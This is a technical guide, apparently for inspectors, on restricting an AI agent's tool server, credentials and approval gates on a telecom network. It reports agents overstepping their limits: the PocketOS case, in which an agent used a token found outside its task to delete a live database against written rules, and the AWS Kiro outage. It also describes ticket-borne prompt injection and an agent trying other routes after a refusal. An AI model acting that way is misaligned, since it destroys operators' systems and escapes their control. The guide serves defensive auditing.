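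A free-text tool also weakens controls that work by tool name. CodiLime gives the example of a tool called `run_raw_command`, which a programmer has marked as needing only read permission. A user allowed to view the network passes the permission check, then sends the command that opens configuration mode. CodiLime attributes the failure to the tool's design, since the permission system worked as configured. Free-text tools also make logs less useful, because a reader can learn little from 400 entries of `run_command` unless the server also records the full text of each command.

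Operators keep free-text tools because they are useful. In Ganjian's lab, the model used Juniper's free-text tool to find software versions, summarise routing sessions, list customer services and check processor load. Writing a separate tool for each job takes time, and an unusual fault may need a command that nobody anticipated. This is a good argument in a lab, and it may also hold on a live network if the devices reject changes from the account in use. The argument is weak if the account can change the network, because there are few common diagnostic commands and wrapping one in its own tool is quick. Juniper's guide takes three short steps to add a tool that shows a router's neighbours.

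Some servers keep the free-text tool but block particular commands. Juniper's server checks each command against patterns in a file named `block.cmd`. The sample file blocks reboot, halt, power-cycle, power-off and zeroize, which wipes the device. The check also catches abbreviated forms of these commands.

Any command the file doesn't list is still allowed. The sample doesn't include `clear bgp neighbor`, which can drop the sessions a router uses to learn its routes. A second sample file, for configuration changes, blocks edits to the root password and users' login credentials but allows an interface to be disabled. Both files are examples, so the inspector should read the operator's own versions and have someone try a blocked command on a lab router to confirm that the running server uses them.

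Tarnbrook should replace `run_command` with narrow tools for the diagnostic commands its agent needs. A narrow tool does one job and accepts only the arguments that job needs, so its permission can match its risk and a reviewer can understand it from a few lines of code.

### What published tool servers restrict

Published network tool servers differ widely in how much they restrict, even when their descriptions sound alike.

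*MCP-Diag* (Lodha, Panchal and Kulkarni, 2026), a research system from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, is at the narrow end of tool access. Its agent has three diagnostic tools: ping, traceroute and dig, which looks up domain names. The server converts their output to structured data before the model reads it, and asks a person to confirm each sensitive operation before running it.

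In 500 trials, the agent had to trace the network path to a popular website and extract the third address along it. It succeeded every time, while a version that wrote its own command lines and read the raw output failed in 0.4% of trials. The structured approach added about a third of a second to a 34-second task and used 3.7 times as much model input.

Lodha and colleagues turned off the confirmation step for those trials so that human reaction time would not affect the measurements. The trials measure how reliably the agent read the output, while the evidence for the safety control comes from a separate functional test. The trials also show that the server can run without confirmation, so an inspector has to check the setting. In the published algorithm, the confirmation message contains the command's name but not its arguments, so a person approving "ping" might not see its target. The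 July 2026 version of MCP replaced the kind of request this confirmation relies on, so anyone who upgrades should test the confirmation step again.

Cisco's *Meraki MCP Server*, for the company's cloud-managed equipment, has only two tools. One searches a catalogue of functions in Cisco's management interface, and the other runs the chosen function. The two tools give access to about 804 functions, according to *The Ultimate MCP Guide for Network Automation* from Itential, an automation supplier. An inspector would learn very little about what the agent can do from a list of the two tools, and should therefore ask for the catalogue.

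The server supports only read operations, but Cisco warns that an agent holding a key with write access might call the management interface directly. The agent would need another tool to do this, such as a built-in shell, which is another reason to capture the list of tools sent to the model.

Cisco's *Catalyst Center MCP Server* exposes functions of a controller for company networks. A Cisco blog post describes agents getting read-only data from Meraki and Catalyst Center through MCP servers. However, Cisco states in the server's documentation that it doesn't enforce read-only access and that its catalogue may include operations that change configuration. An inspector should go by the documentation because it is more specific. One sample prompt in the documentation tells the agent not to make any changes, but Cisco notes that the server won't prevent them.

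| Server | What an agent can call | Restriction in the server | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junos MCP Server | Free-text commands; loading and committing a configuration | Pattern files block listed commands and settings; HTTP access normally requires a token | Completing the pattern files and removing unneeded tools |
| MCP-Diag | Ping, traceroute and dig | A fixed set of tools; a person confirms sensitive operations | Keeping confirmation on |
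| Meraki MCP Server | Search, plus any read-only function in the catalogue | No write operations | Supplying a read-only key |
| Catalyst Center MCP Server | A generated catalogue, possibly with changes | None beyond the account's permissions | Restricting the account and protecting the connection |
| Network MCP Docker Suite | Ten servers, including direct device logins and pipeline jobs | Varies by server; connections need no authentication | Adding authentication and choosing which servers to run |

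### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

For users who don't want the model to change devices, Ganjian suggests unticking Juniper's configuration tool in the agent's software. This hides the tool from the model, but the server still offers it to any other program that connects. In that lab, the server started without any tokens and logged a warning that it was "open to all clients". Juniper's current version won't start over HTTP without a token unless someone sets an explicit override, which works only for connections from the same machine.

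CodiLime's demonstration filters the tool list on the server, so a user with viewing rights receives 12 tools and an administrator receives all 47. Filtering keeps the model from wasting steps on tools it can't use, and leaves fewer powerful tools that text planted in a ticket could steer it towards. But a program can send a `tools/call` request naming a hidden tool without first asking for the list. CodiLime explains that the server may then run the tool unless it checks permission again when the call arrives.

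That second check is easy to omit. In CodiLime's published code, the programmer attaches it to each tool separately. If the programmer forgets it on a new tool, any caller with a valid token can use that tool, even though the filter might hide it from some of them. Juniper's server keeps the tool list separate from the table that connects tool names to code, so a tool deleted only from the list might still work.

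To check whether a removed tool still works, the inspector arranges a negative test, which is a supervised attempt at a forbidden action. Suppose Tarnbrook reports that it has removed `run_command`. Someone uses the agent's own token to call `run_command` by name on a lab switch, with a harmless command that displays the software version. The server should return an "unknown tool" or permission error. If it returns a version number, the tool still works, even if it no longer appears in the tool list.

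Operators often can't edit the code of a third-party server, but they can place a gateway in front of it that checks the tool's name against a policy file and blocks calls the policy doesn't permit. This only works if no one can reach the server by another route, so the inspector should try connecting to the server directly.

The current Model Context Protocol rules require HTTP requests to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can read it without opening the body. They also define an error for headers that don't match the body. A good way to test this check is to send a request that names a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body.

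### What MCP's authorisation standard covers

Suppliers may say their servers support MCP authorisation, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines for servers that agents reach over HTTP. The agent's software obtains a token from an authorisation server and sends it with every request. The tool server must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for that tool server. It must not accept other tokens or pass them on. Tokens can carry scopes, which are named permissions. If a request needs a scope the token lacks, the tool server should answer with error 403.

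CodiLime's sample token contains permissions for all five servers in the demonstration and names "mcp-client" as its intended recipient. The current specification requires each server to confirm that a token was meant for it, so that a token stolen from the log server can't also give access to the server that configures routers.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and its authorisation standard doesn't apply when the agent's software starts the tool server as a local program and talks to it directly. The server then takes its credentials from its local environment, and in practice anyone who can start the program can use the access those credentials give. An inspector should therefore check who can log in to the machine.

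The standard also doesn't specify which scope a particular tool should need. CodiLime's *Six MCP security gaps when AI tools access network infrastructure* distinguishes whether a program may connect from whether this user may take this action on this device now. MCP helps with the first. The specification requires servers to have access controls, but the developer decides what they contain, which account the server uses on the devices, and any rules about arguments or approval. Tarnbrook's server could therefore comply with the authorisation standard and still let the agent reconfigure a core router.

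When a call is refused with a 403 error, the standard lets the agent's software ask the authorisation server for a token with more scopes. This step is optional for an agent working on its own behalf. If Tarnbrook's authorisation server grants such requests automatically, a refusal only delays the agent by a few seconds. The inspector should therefore check all the scopes the agent's software could obtain, as well as those in its current token.

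### Read tools that reveal too much

Read access alone can be enough to cause serious harm. Juniper warns that data from the tool server for Mist, its cloud-managed network product, may include Wi-Fi passwords, the secrets that devices share with login servers, and credentials for monitoring equipment. Some of these credentials also grant write access, so a read-only agent could pass one to someone who then uses it to make changes.

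Topology, meaning which devices exist and how they connect, is sensitive too. A full map shows an attacker which two routers to disable to cut off a town. Even the names and argument descriptions in the tool list can reveal what actions are possible and how the operator names its devices.

The inspector can divide the read tools into those that return status, such as a port's error count, and those that return configuration, secrets or maps. For Tarnbrook, `get_port_settings` should return one port's settings and no secrets. An agent that repairs single ports should not have `get_full_config`. To check whether the read tools expose secrets, the inspector can put a recognisable fake password in a lab switch's configuration, call every read tool against that switch, and search the results for the password.

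Tool results also go to the model, which may run on another company's computers. Juniper advises customers to use its Junos server only if company policy allows them to send device data to language-model services. The inspector should ask for that policy and check that it covers the most sensitive tool on the list, because approval to send error counts doesn't extend to complete configurations.

### Third-party tools and changing versions

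The inventory should record who published each tool server, where the operator obtained it and the exact version. A name alone can mislead, because different servers can have similar names. Juniper's project is `junos-mcp-server`, while *junos-mcp*, a page from the software security company Socket, describes an independent package with one maintainer and 29 versions. That package may be good, but an approval for one doesn't cover the other.

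Tool names can also clash within one agent. MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The agent's software should add something to tell them apart, and the specification advises against relying on the server's name because two servers can share it. If Tarnbrook's policy approves a tool by name alone, it could also allow a different tool with the same name from a second server.

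Version pinning means fixing the software to one reviewed release so that it changes only when someone decides to change it. The update instructions for Cisco DevNet's suite instead tell users to fetch the latest code and rebuild. That is normal for a demonstration, but on a live network it could add a tool that no one had reviewed. However, a pinned server doesn't receive security fixes until someone tests and installs them, so the inspector should look for a record of recent reviews as well as the pinned version number.

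Sometimes an agent's tools change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Cisco matches each release of its Catalyst Center server to a release of the controller, so a routine controller upgrade brings a new catalogue of functions. At Tarnbrook, the team that upgrades the controller may not know that the agent's inventory depends on it.

Operators can't pin the version of a service that the supplier hosts. Cisco's terms for its network tool servers allow tools and their schemas to change without notice. A hosted server can also bypass an existing control. Customers can limit use of the Meraki management interface to approved internet addresses, but Cisco acknowledges that its hosted server doesn't yet enforce this, so someone with a valid key could get in through that server from an unapproved address. The self-hosted version makes its requests from the customer's own address.

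Changes to a tool's description deserve as much attention as changes to its code, because the model reads the description and acts on it. Someone who controlled a tool server could add an instruction to a description to call `get_full_config` before every diagnosis, without altering any function. Servers can notify the agent's software when the tool list changes, but the software has to subscribe to these notices, and MCP recommends but does not require them.

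A more dependable method is to have a separate program export the full tool list every day, compare it with the approved copy and disable any new or altered tool until someone reviews it. The inspector can test this by having someone change one word of a tool's description on the lab server. If the agent can still call the altered tool the next day and nobody has received an alert, the check isn't working.

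## Credentials: whose authority the agent uses

Even if Tarnbrook removes the five undocumented tools, its tool server will still log in to devices as `netadmin`, an account with full rights on all 1,200 access switches and 40 core routers. A nightly backup script and several engineers also use this account. To repair customers' links, the agent only needs to reset ports and reapply templates on the access switches.

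A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that proves an identity. Its scope covers the devices it works on, the operations it allows there, and the period for which it is valid. The `netadmin` password is too broad in all three. Its access to the routers is the most serious problem, because a mistake on one could cut off a town. Even without that access, the agent could erase the configuration of any of 1,200 switches at any hour, whether or not there was a fault to repair.

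### From the alarm to the switch

One repair uses several credentials. The inspector follows them in order and notes which identity each system receives.

| Step | Credential | Identity received |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system starts the agent | A key for the agent's software | The monitoring system |
| The agent calls the tool server | The agent's token | The agent |
| The tool server logs in to the switch | The `netadmin` password | `netadmin` |

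The agent's identity is lost at the last step, and no person's identity appears anywhere because an alarm started the run. As CodiLime points out, a device reached this way receives a valid login and a stream of commands. It receives no information about who asked for the change, whether anyone approved it, or whether text in a ticket influenced it.

The inspector repeats this for every tool, since the inventory, the ticket system and any network controller may each have its own credential.

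### Four ways to give an agent access

| Design | What the device's log shows | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | `netadmin` | Full rights on 1,240 devices until someone changes the password |
| Separate identity for each agent | The agent's name | The agent's rights until someone disables its account |
| Authority delegated from a named user | The user's role and, if the credential carries it, the user's name | That user's rights until the credential expires |
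| Proxy that holds the secret | The account the proxy used | From the agent, only the ability to send requests; from the proxy, every secret in it |

#### A shared service account

This is Tarnbrook's current design. CodiLime's *Beyond MCP* describes it as the usual design for tool servers that reach network devices, but gives no count to support this. The log may also record the address a login came from, which could distinguish the tool server from an engineer's laptop but won't distinguish two agents on the same server.

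Shared credentials also tend to go unchanged for a long time, because many programs depend on them and teams put off the trouble of changing them. If Tarnbrook changed the `netadmin` password tonight, the backup script would fail unless someone updated the script at the same time.

Juniper advises customers to use SSH keys instead of password logins for its tool server in production. Keys are much harder to guess, but a stolen key file gives a thief the same rights as a stolen password.

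#### A separate identity for each agent

If the agent has its own account, say `agent-link`, Tarnbrook can see which changes the agent made and can disable the account without stopping the backups. The switch's log still doesn't show which alarm or ticket led to a change. To make that traceable, the tool server has to record the run and the change record, with a time or session number that matches the switch's log entry.

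An engineer in a hurry may create `agent-link` by copying the rights of `netadmin`. The logs then show which actions were taken through the agent's account, but anyone who steals its credentials gets the same access as before. The inspector should therefore compare the rights of the two accounts, not just check that the agent has its own.

#### Authority delegated from a named user

An agent can act with the authority of the person who gave it the task, so that it can do no more than that person. CodiLime built a demonstration of this. When an engineer asks a question, the tool server takes the token from the engineer's login and presents it to a certificate authority, a program that signs keys. The server gets back an SSH certificate that is valid for 60 seconds and uses it to log in to the device. The private key exists only in the server's memory.

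The certificate contains Bob's role, his username and the number of his login session. The device's log therefore identifies him even though many people share the login account, `net-operator`. The certificate's serial number also appears in the logs of the certificate authority and the tool server, so an investigator can match the records without guessing from timestamps.

The certificate's 60-second limit is useful but leaves some risks. SSH checks a certificate's dates only at login, so an open session can continue after the certificate expires. CodiLime reduces this risk by refusing interactive sessions. The certificate also isn't limited to one switch, because the same role accounts exist on every device. An attacker who took over the tool server could use the engineers' tokens passing through it to request new certificates until those tokens expired.

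Delegation doesn't fit Tarnbrook's agent very well, because an alarm starts the run at three in the morning, when there is no user to delegate authority. If the server kept the on-call engineer's token, the agent's changes would appear in the log under her name, even though she was asleep when it made them. It is better to give an agent that starts from alarms its own identity, and to use a ticket or change record as the authority for each run.

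A user's rights can also be far wider than the task. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* gives the agent a subset of the user's permissions, which a delegation record defines. In terms of sets:

rights for the run = rights of the user ∩ rights approved for the agent

An administrator could then use the agent to reset a switch port but not to reconfigure a router. A trainee with only viewing rights could not use it to make any changes.

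#### A proxy that holds the secret

In NVIDIA's design, a credential proxy holds the credentials. The agent requests an action, and the proxy makes the call with the right credential. The agent can't reveal a password it has never received, which matters if it reads text written by customers. NVIDIA also requires the destination to be on a network allowlist and the category of action to be permitted.

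Tarnbrook's tool server already keeps the `netadmin` password out of the model's prompt, but that may not be enough. If the agent's software runs on the same machine and under the same operating-system account as the server, the agent could use a built-in command shell to read the password from the server's settings file. The inspector should ask for the file's permissions and have someone try to open it from the agent's account.

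An attacker who controls the agent can still make any request the proxy allows. The proxy also has to record which agent made each request, or they will all appear under the proxy's own account name.

A proxy determines only where the secret is kept, so Tarnbrook could combine it with a separate identity. This is probably the best combination for an alarm-driven repair agent, provided the identity has narrow permissions and works only while a ticket is open.

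### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person it acts for. In CodiLime's example, an operator with view-only access to the network tells an agent that there is a loop and asks it to shut down an interface immediately. The request sounds technically plausible. If the agent has a tool that can change the interface and nothing checks the operator's role, the agent shuts the interface down.

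At Tarnbrook, service-desk staff can write tickets but can't log in to switches. If one of them writes that a port needs its template reapplied and the agent treats this as an instruction, that person has changed a switch without permission, perhaps with good intentions. A customer whose words end up in a ticket could do the same. CodiLime cites a widely discussed scenario from 2025 in which an agent with elevated rights to a Supabase database reads an attacker's support ticket and carries out the commands hidden in it, exposing private data.

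The remedy is for software outside the model to check both the requester's rights and the agent's on every call. When an alarm starts the run, there is no requester to check, so the permission has to come from a record that neither the service desk nor the customer can write to.

To test whether the agent is limited to the user's permissions, a person with read-only access asks it to reset a port on a lab switch. If the model declines, this shows very little, because another wording might succeed. Someone should then send the same call directly to the tool server with that person's token, and the server should refuse it and log the refusal.

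#### What sub-agents inherit

Some agents start other agents to do part of a task. Tarnbrook's agent might start one to search a week of logs and another to read the ticket history. If it gives them its own token, the sub-agent that reads customers' text in the tickets can also change switches.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners says agents should not change their own privileges. They should pass on authority without approval only if the grant has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of delegation. For the ticket reader, that chain might show that alarm 4471 started the link agent, which gave the ticket reader access to one ticket for five minutes. The guidance also suggests separate roles for organising the work, reading data and taking action.

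The inspector should find out how the sub-agent gets its credential. If the sub-agent runs in the same process as its parent and reads the same settings file, it has the parent's rights, whatever rights the design document lists. If it has a separate credential, the inspector can run a simple negative test by using that credential to request a port reset on a lab switch and confirming that the request is refused.

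### Two incidents involving excess permissions

These incidents involved a small software company's database and a cloud billing tool, not a telecom network. In both, permissions were wider than someone expected.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database dates the loss of its live database to 24 April 2026. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test environment. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

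The agent needed a credential for this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the live volume and the backups kept in it, in a single request that took nine seconds. The project's written rules against destructive commands did not prevent the deletion.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway did have tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that the token in this case covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

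Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens that limit where a token works but, apart from a separate scheme for third-party applications, none that limit what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the volume.

Crane's post, written while the data was still missing, describes restoring a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway now delays deletions requested through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made in its dashboard.

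Nobody had given the agent this token, so a list of the credentials issued to the agent would not have included it. The inspector should therefore also ask for a search of every file and environment variable that the agent's operating-system account can read. At Tarnbrook, one forgotten SSH key in a home directory could undo all the work on `netadmin`.

#### The AWS outage, December 2025

The press account comes from the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' summary of 20 February 2026, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let its Kiro coding agent make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. The Stack quotes the newspaper's source, a senior Amazon employee, as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and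 that there had been two outages, "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected the explanation and attributed the event to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", which it said could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and according to The Decoder, it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

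The two accounts differ on the cause but are compatible on the permissions. An engineer's role allowed too much, and an agent working under that role could use all of its permissions. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same change, but its statement doesn't establish whether a person would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon has since required peer review for production access. An inspector would also want to see the role's old and new permissions, which the statement doesn't list.

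### Enforcement on the device

If an account has more rights than it needs, a mistake in the tool server can reach the device unchecked. Most network equipment can itself refuse particular commands or changes, and this protection still works when someone bypasses the tool server and connects directly.

#### Command authorisation through TACACS+

Devices use the TACACS+ protocol to check with a central server who may log in and what they may do, and to send it records of what they did. The IETF specification describes two ways to authorise commands.

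With session-based authorisation, the server usually returns a privilege level from 0 to 15 at login, and the device allows whatever its own configuration assigns to that level. Each level includes everything below it. Level 1 is normally for ordinary users and level 15 for administrators. This suits Tarnbrook's agent badly, because its two operations don't match any one level. A level high enough to change a port may also allow many other changes.

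With command-based authorisation, the device checks each command with the server before running it. In CodiLime's demonstration, a free-text tool was wrongly marked as read-only. Bob could call it, but the TACACS+ server refused the command that opens configuration mode because his role didn't include it.

The rules need careful reading, though. CodiLime's sample profile for read-only users first refuses any command containing "configure" or "write". It then permits commands that begin with `show`, `ip route` or `ip addr`, and refuses everything else.

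That final refusal is what an inspector hopes to see. But on the Linux-based devices in the demonstration, `ip route` can delete routes as well as list them, and the profile doesn't distinguish between the two. The operating system might still block a deletion if the account lacks permission, so someone should test this on a lab device.

The specification leaves much of a device's behaviour to the manufacturer and the operator. The inspector therefore reads the device's own configuration and looks for the following:

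- Whether the device asks about every command or only receives a level at login.
- What it does when no TACACS+ server answers. CodiLime's devices refuse the command. Others may fall back to a local account with wider rights.
- Whether the console, the serial port used for local access, follows the same rules. Operators often allow every command there because the equipment is in a locked room. That reasoning fails if the agent can reach the port over the network through a console server.
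- Whether the device sends a record of every command, including those it authorised in some other way. An operator has to configure this separately.

Denying commands when the server is unreachable means that a network fault could prevent the agent from repairing that same fault. This seems acceptable for Tarnbrook, because an engineer can use an emergency account that the agent can't access.

The connection to the server needs checking too. The original protocol only obscures its messages with a weak method. According to the IETF specification, someone on the path could read and alter them, including the command records an inspector would rely on, so operators must keep this traffic on a separate, secure network. *Terminal Access Controller Access-Control System Plus (TACACS+) over TLS 1.3* (Dahm, Heasley and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weak method with TLS, the encryption that protects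 websites. New deployments should use it, and a device must not revert to the unprotected version if the secure connection fails. The port number is a quick sign of which version is in use, normally 300 with TLS and 49 without.

#### NETCONF access control

For changes sent as structured data, rules can refer to individual settings instead of matching text. *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (RFC 8341; Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018), written for NETCONF and RESTCONF, puts users in groups and gives each group an ordered list of rules. The device applies the first rule that matches a request. If none matches, it normally uses the defaults below.

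| Setting | Default | Why the inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| `enable-nacm` | true | At "false", the device permits every request |
| `read-default` | permit | An account with no rules can read almost everything |
| `write-default` | deny | At "permit", any change that no rule forbids goes through |
| `exec-default` | permit | An operation added by a software upgrade may be available at once |
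| `enable-external-groups` | true | The login server can place the agent in further groups |

If `agent-link` can log in to a core router but belongs to no group there, the router's defaults block it from making changes but let it read nearly the whole configuration. It is safer for Tarnbrook not to let the account log in to the routers at all.

On an access switch that uses the standard data model for interfaces, the agent's rules might look like this:

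```xml
<rule-list>
  <name>link-agent-rules</name>
  <group>link-agent</group>
  <rule>
    <name>update-ports</name>
    <path xmlns:if="urn:ietf:params:xml:ns:yang:ietf-interfaces">
      /if:interfaces/if:interface
    </path>
    <access-operations>read update</access-operations>
    <action>permit</action>
  </rule>
  <rule>
    <name>deny-other-changes</name>
    <access-operations>create update delete</access-operations>
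    <action>deny</action>
  </rule>
</rule-list>
```

The agent may read ports and update their existing settings. The `deny-other-changes` rule blocks every other change, even if a later list permits it for another group the agent belongs to. An earlier list could still permit such a change, so the inspector has to read all the lists in order.

These rules are much narrower than `netadmin`, but they still allow more than the task needs. They cover every port, including the uplink that connects the switch to the rest of the network, unless Tarnbrook names the permitted ports in the path. They also restrict which settings the agent may change but not the values it may choose, so they can't ensure that a change matches the approved template. They may be too strict if a template has to restore a missing setting, because the device treats that as a "create" and refuses it.

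Bierman and Bjorklund describe several other features that affect an inspection:

- A recovery session bypasses every rule. The manufacturer decides how such a session starts, so the inspector should ask and confirm that the agent can't open one.
- When a rule blocks a read, the device leaves the data out of its reply without reporting an error. A tester has to compare the reply with a complete copy.
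- The device counts refused operations and refused changes since its last restart. After a negative test, the relevant counter should have risen.
- The model doesn't control local files, and it is written for NETCONF and RESTCONF. If `agent-link` can also open a command line, the operator needs TACACS+ or something similar there as well.

### Checking Tarnbrook's credential

After establishing the route and the device's own rules, the inspector can examine the credential. The same questions apply to a password, a key or a token.

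| Check | Question | Finding for `netadmin` |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who is responsible for it today? | An engineer who left last year |
| Scope | Which devices and operations does it allow? | Everything on 1,240 devices |
| Lifetime | When does it expire? | Never |
| Storage | Where are the copies, and who can read them? | The tool server, the backup script and a team password store |
| Rotation | When did someone last change it? | 19 months ago |
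| Revocation time | How long does it take to stop working? | Nobody has measured it |
| Unused rights | Which rights has the agent not used in 90 days? | The account's log can't show this |

The last finding results from sharing the account. The backup script logs in to every device each night, so `netadmin` appears to need access to all 1,240. Tarnbrook could filter the records by the tool server's address to count only the agent's logins. An unused right may still be needed for rare faults, but this agent has no approved tasks on core routers.

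Revocation time deserves a measurement, because several delays can add up. With short-lived certificates, the longest wait is roughly

T = remaining life of the login token + life of the certificate + longest permitted session

If these are 15 minutes, 1 minute and 10 minutes, a thief could keep working for 26 minutes after Tarnbrook disabled the user. CodiLime says that revoking a user immediately stops new certificates from being issued. But it describes a certificate authority that verifies tokens with the login system's public keys, and that check alone wouldn't show that the session had been cancelled. The inspector can test this by having staff disable a test user while a program requests a harmless reading every few seconds, and noting when the device first refuses.

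The joint guidance recommends issuing credentials for privileged actions only when they are needed. This would also help Tarnbrook meet the UK code's requirement to tie such access to a ticket, and it would greatly reduce exposure. If the agent makes 20 repairs a day, and each needs write access to one switch for three minutes, it needs one device-hour of access a day. The `netadmin` password provides 29,760 device-hours a day (1,240 devices × 24 hours).

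To get there, Tarnbrook would create `agent-link` on the switches only, restrict it to the two operations and enable it for one switch while that switch's ticket is open. Tarnbrook would also give the backup script its own read-only account. It would then have to change the `netadmin` password, because old copies would remain in the tool server's settings file and in any backups of that machine. An inspector who returns afterwards should have someone confirm that the old password fails on a switch and that the new agent credential fails on a core router.

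## Action allowlists and approval gates

Suppose Tarnbrook has replaced `netadmin` with the narrow `agent-link` account. Its switches now reject most changes the agent doesn't need to make. They still can't check whether the settings they receive match an approved template, or whether anyone approved this change tonight. Software outside the model has to check both before the tool server logs in.

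How much protection that software gives depends on what it compares the model's request with.

### Four ways to check a request

**A denylist** names forbidden actions and allows everything else. Juniper's file of blocked commands works this way. Someone has to think of every harmful action in advance, and if an update adds a tool to Tarnbrook's server, the denylist allows it immediately.

**An allowlist of tool names** would contain Tarnbrook's nine approved tools, so calls to a new tool would fail until someone added it. But the allowlist wouldn't check a call's arguments, so it would allow `apply_template` on a core router.

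**An allowlist that also checks arguments** can require the device to be one of the 1,200 access switches, the port to be a customer's port and the template to be one of two. This is much better, but if each switch has 24 customer ports, the list still allows 57,600 different template changes at any moment, whether or not those ports have faults.

An approval gate checks the open change record and allows the agent to make only the one change described there.

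| Request | Denylist | Tool names | Names and arguments | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approved template on the approved port | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `start_pipeline`, which nobody thought to forbid | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The template on a core router | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| The template on a healthy switch with no change record | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

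Tarnbrook needs the approval gate only for the two tools that execute changes. An argument allowlist is enough for the read tools, because an engineer shouldn't have to approve a request for a port's error count.

Both of the stricter checks work best with narrow tools, because software can't easily compare a free-text command with a list. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents in IT operations, similarly predicts that agents will gain authority through many narrow, reversible actions with conditions a machine can check, not through broader shell access.

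### How the gate decides

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, built and tested a gate for network changes. In short form, its logic is:

```text
check(request):
    record = fetch the change record from the change system

    if record is missing or has no identifier      -> refuse
    if record.status is not "approved"             -> refuse
    if the maintenance window is not open          -> refuse
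    if request.tool   differs from record.tool     -> refuse
    if request.device differs from record.device   -> refuse
    if request.patch  differs from record.patch    -> refuse

    run the request
```

The maintenance window is the period in which the operator has agreed to make the change. The patch is the exact set of configuration lines to add, alter or remove.

The gate has to fetch the approval record itself. The agent may supply the record's number but not its contents, because text planted in a ticket could lead the agent to supply a forged approval.

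Tarnbrook's approval record might contain only "reapply business-1g". If someone edits that template after the approval, the name will still match even though the settings have changed. It is safer to record the full settings, or a hash of them (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes), and check the exact patch against that record before the tool server sends it.

#### Approvals that go stale

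In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the complete call when it asks for approval and later runs the saved copy, so the arguments can't change in between. However, the network can change while the request waits for approval. If an engineer approves a repair after an hour, the port may have recovered or a colleague may have replaced the switch.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes an approval that works once and lapses if the target, the value or the relevant state changes. In its example, someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, so the approval no longer authorises the payment. Tarnbrook's gate could reread the port's settings just before the change, refuse if they differ from what the engineer saw, and then mark the record as used after the change. The logic above neither rereads the settings nor marks the record as used, so the agent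 could repeat an approved change until the window closed.

#### Who holds the credential

An approval gate is only useful if the agent can't bypass it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that when a person merges code on GitHub, the same login usually both approves and performs the merge. With an agent, a person may still be reviewing a change while the agent's process already holds a credential that can make it. The paper proposes giving the credential only to the component that checks the approval. At Tarnbrook, that component could be the credential proxy.

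#### Standing approvals

When an alarm starts the agent at three in the morning, an operator may not want to wake an engineer to approve each port repair. Tarnbrook could approve routine repairs in advance, but a year-long approval for both templates on every access switch would make the gate no stricter than an argument allowlist.

A narrower option is to have the monitoring system open a record for a single port when that port raises an alarm, with the record expiring after 30 minutes. Someone able to trigger a false alarm could then open a record, but only for a standard repair to that port. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) also recommends approvals limited in time and scope, and treats them as an addition to fixed policy checks, not a replacement.

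### What happens after a refusal

A refused request must not reach the device, and the gate should log the request with the reason for refusal. The gate should refuse when it can't decide, for example because the change system is down. An inspector can test this by having someone disconnect the lab gate from the change system and send an otherwise valid request. If the change runs, an outage of the change system would remove the control.

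When a gate blocks an action, the fault still needs attention. The gate that Shayoni and colleagues tested substitutes a safer action. It tries to fetch logs, then read measurements, then search the runbook (the repair guide), and finally open an incident ticket. An inspector should check that the agent's permissions cover whichever fallback Tarnbrook uses, and that a person sees the result. Otherwise the agent might keep collecting logs while the customer stays offline.

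The message a gate returns when it refuses a tool call affects what the model does next. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that checks every tool call against a formal policy and blocks forbidden calls before they run. In tests with five models on simulated customer-service tasks, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. Telling the model which rule it had broken reduced repeated blocked calls, and four of the five models completed more tasks than they did after a bare refusal.

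The disadvantage is that a model may use the explanation to look for a way around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports an interview with a software practitioner who refused several permission requests, then saw the agent try a different approach and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the original refusal. The inspector should read the calls that follow each refusal in the log. If the gate refuses `apply_template` and the agent then tries `start_pipeline`, the second attempt should also fail, and someone should be notified.

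*LEANGUARD* can also search for a similar call that the policy allows. It found one for 88 of 252 calls refused because of their arguments. This could save time when a date is mistyped, but it seems a poor idea for live network changes, because the nearest permitted call might target someone else's switch. Tarnbrook would do better to send any corrected request through the gate as a new one.

### Testing the checks against planted instructions

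Most of the network-specific evidence on these checks comes from NetInjectBench, published in July 2026. It measures how often text planted in operational material leads a model to take an unsafe action, and which defences prevent this.

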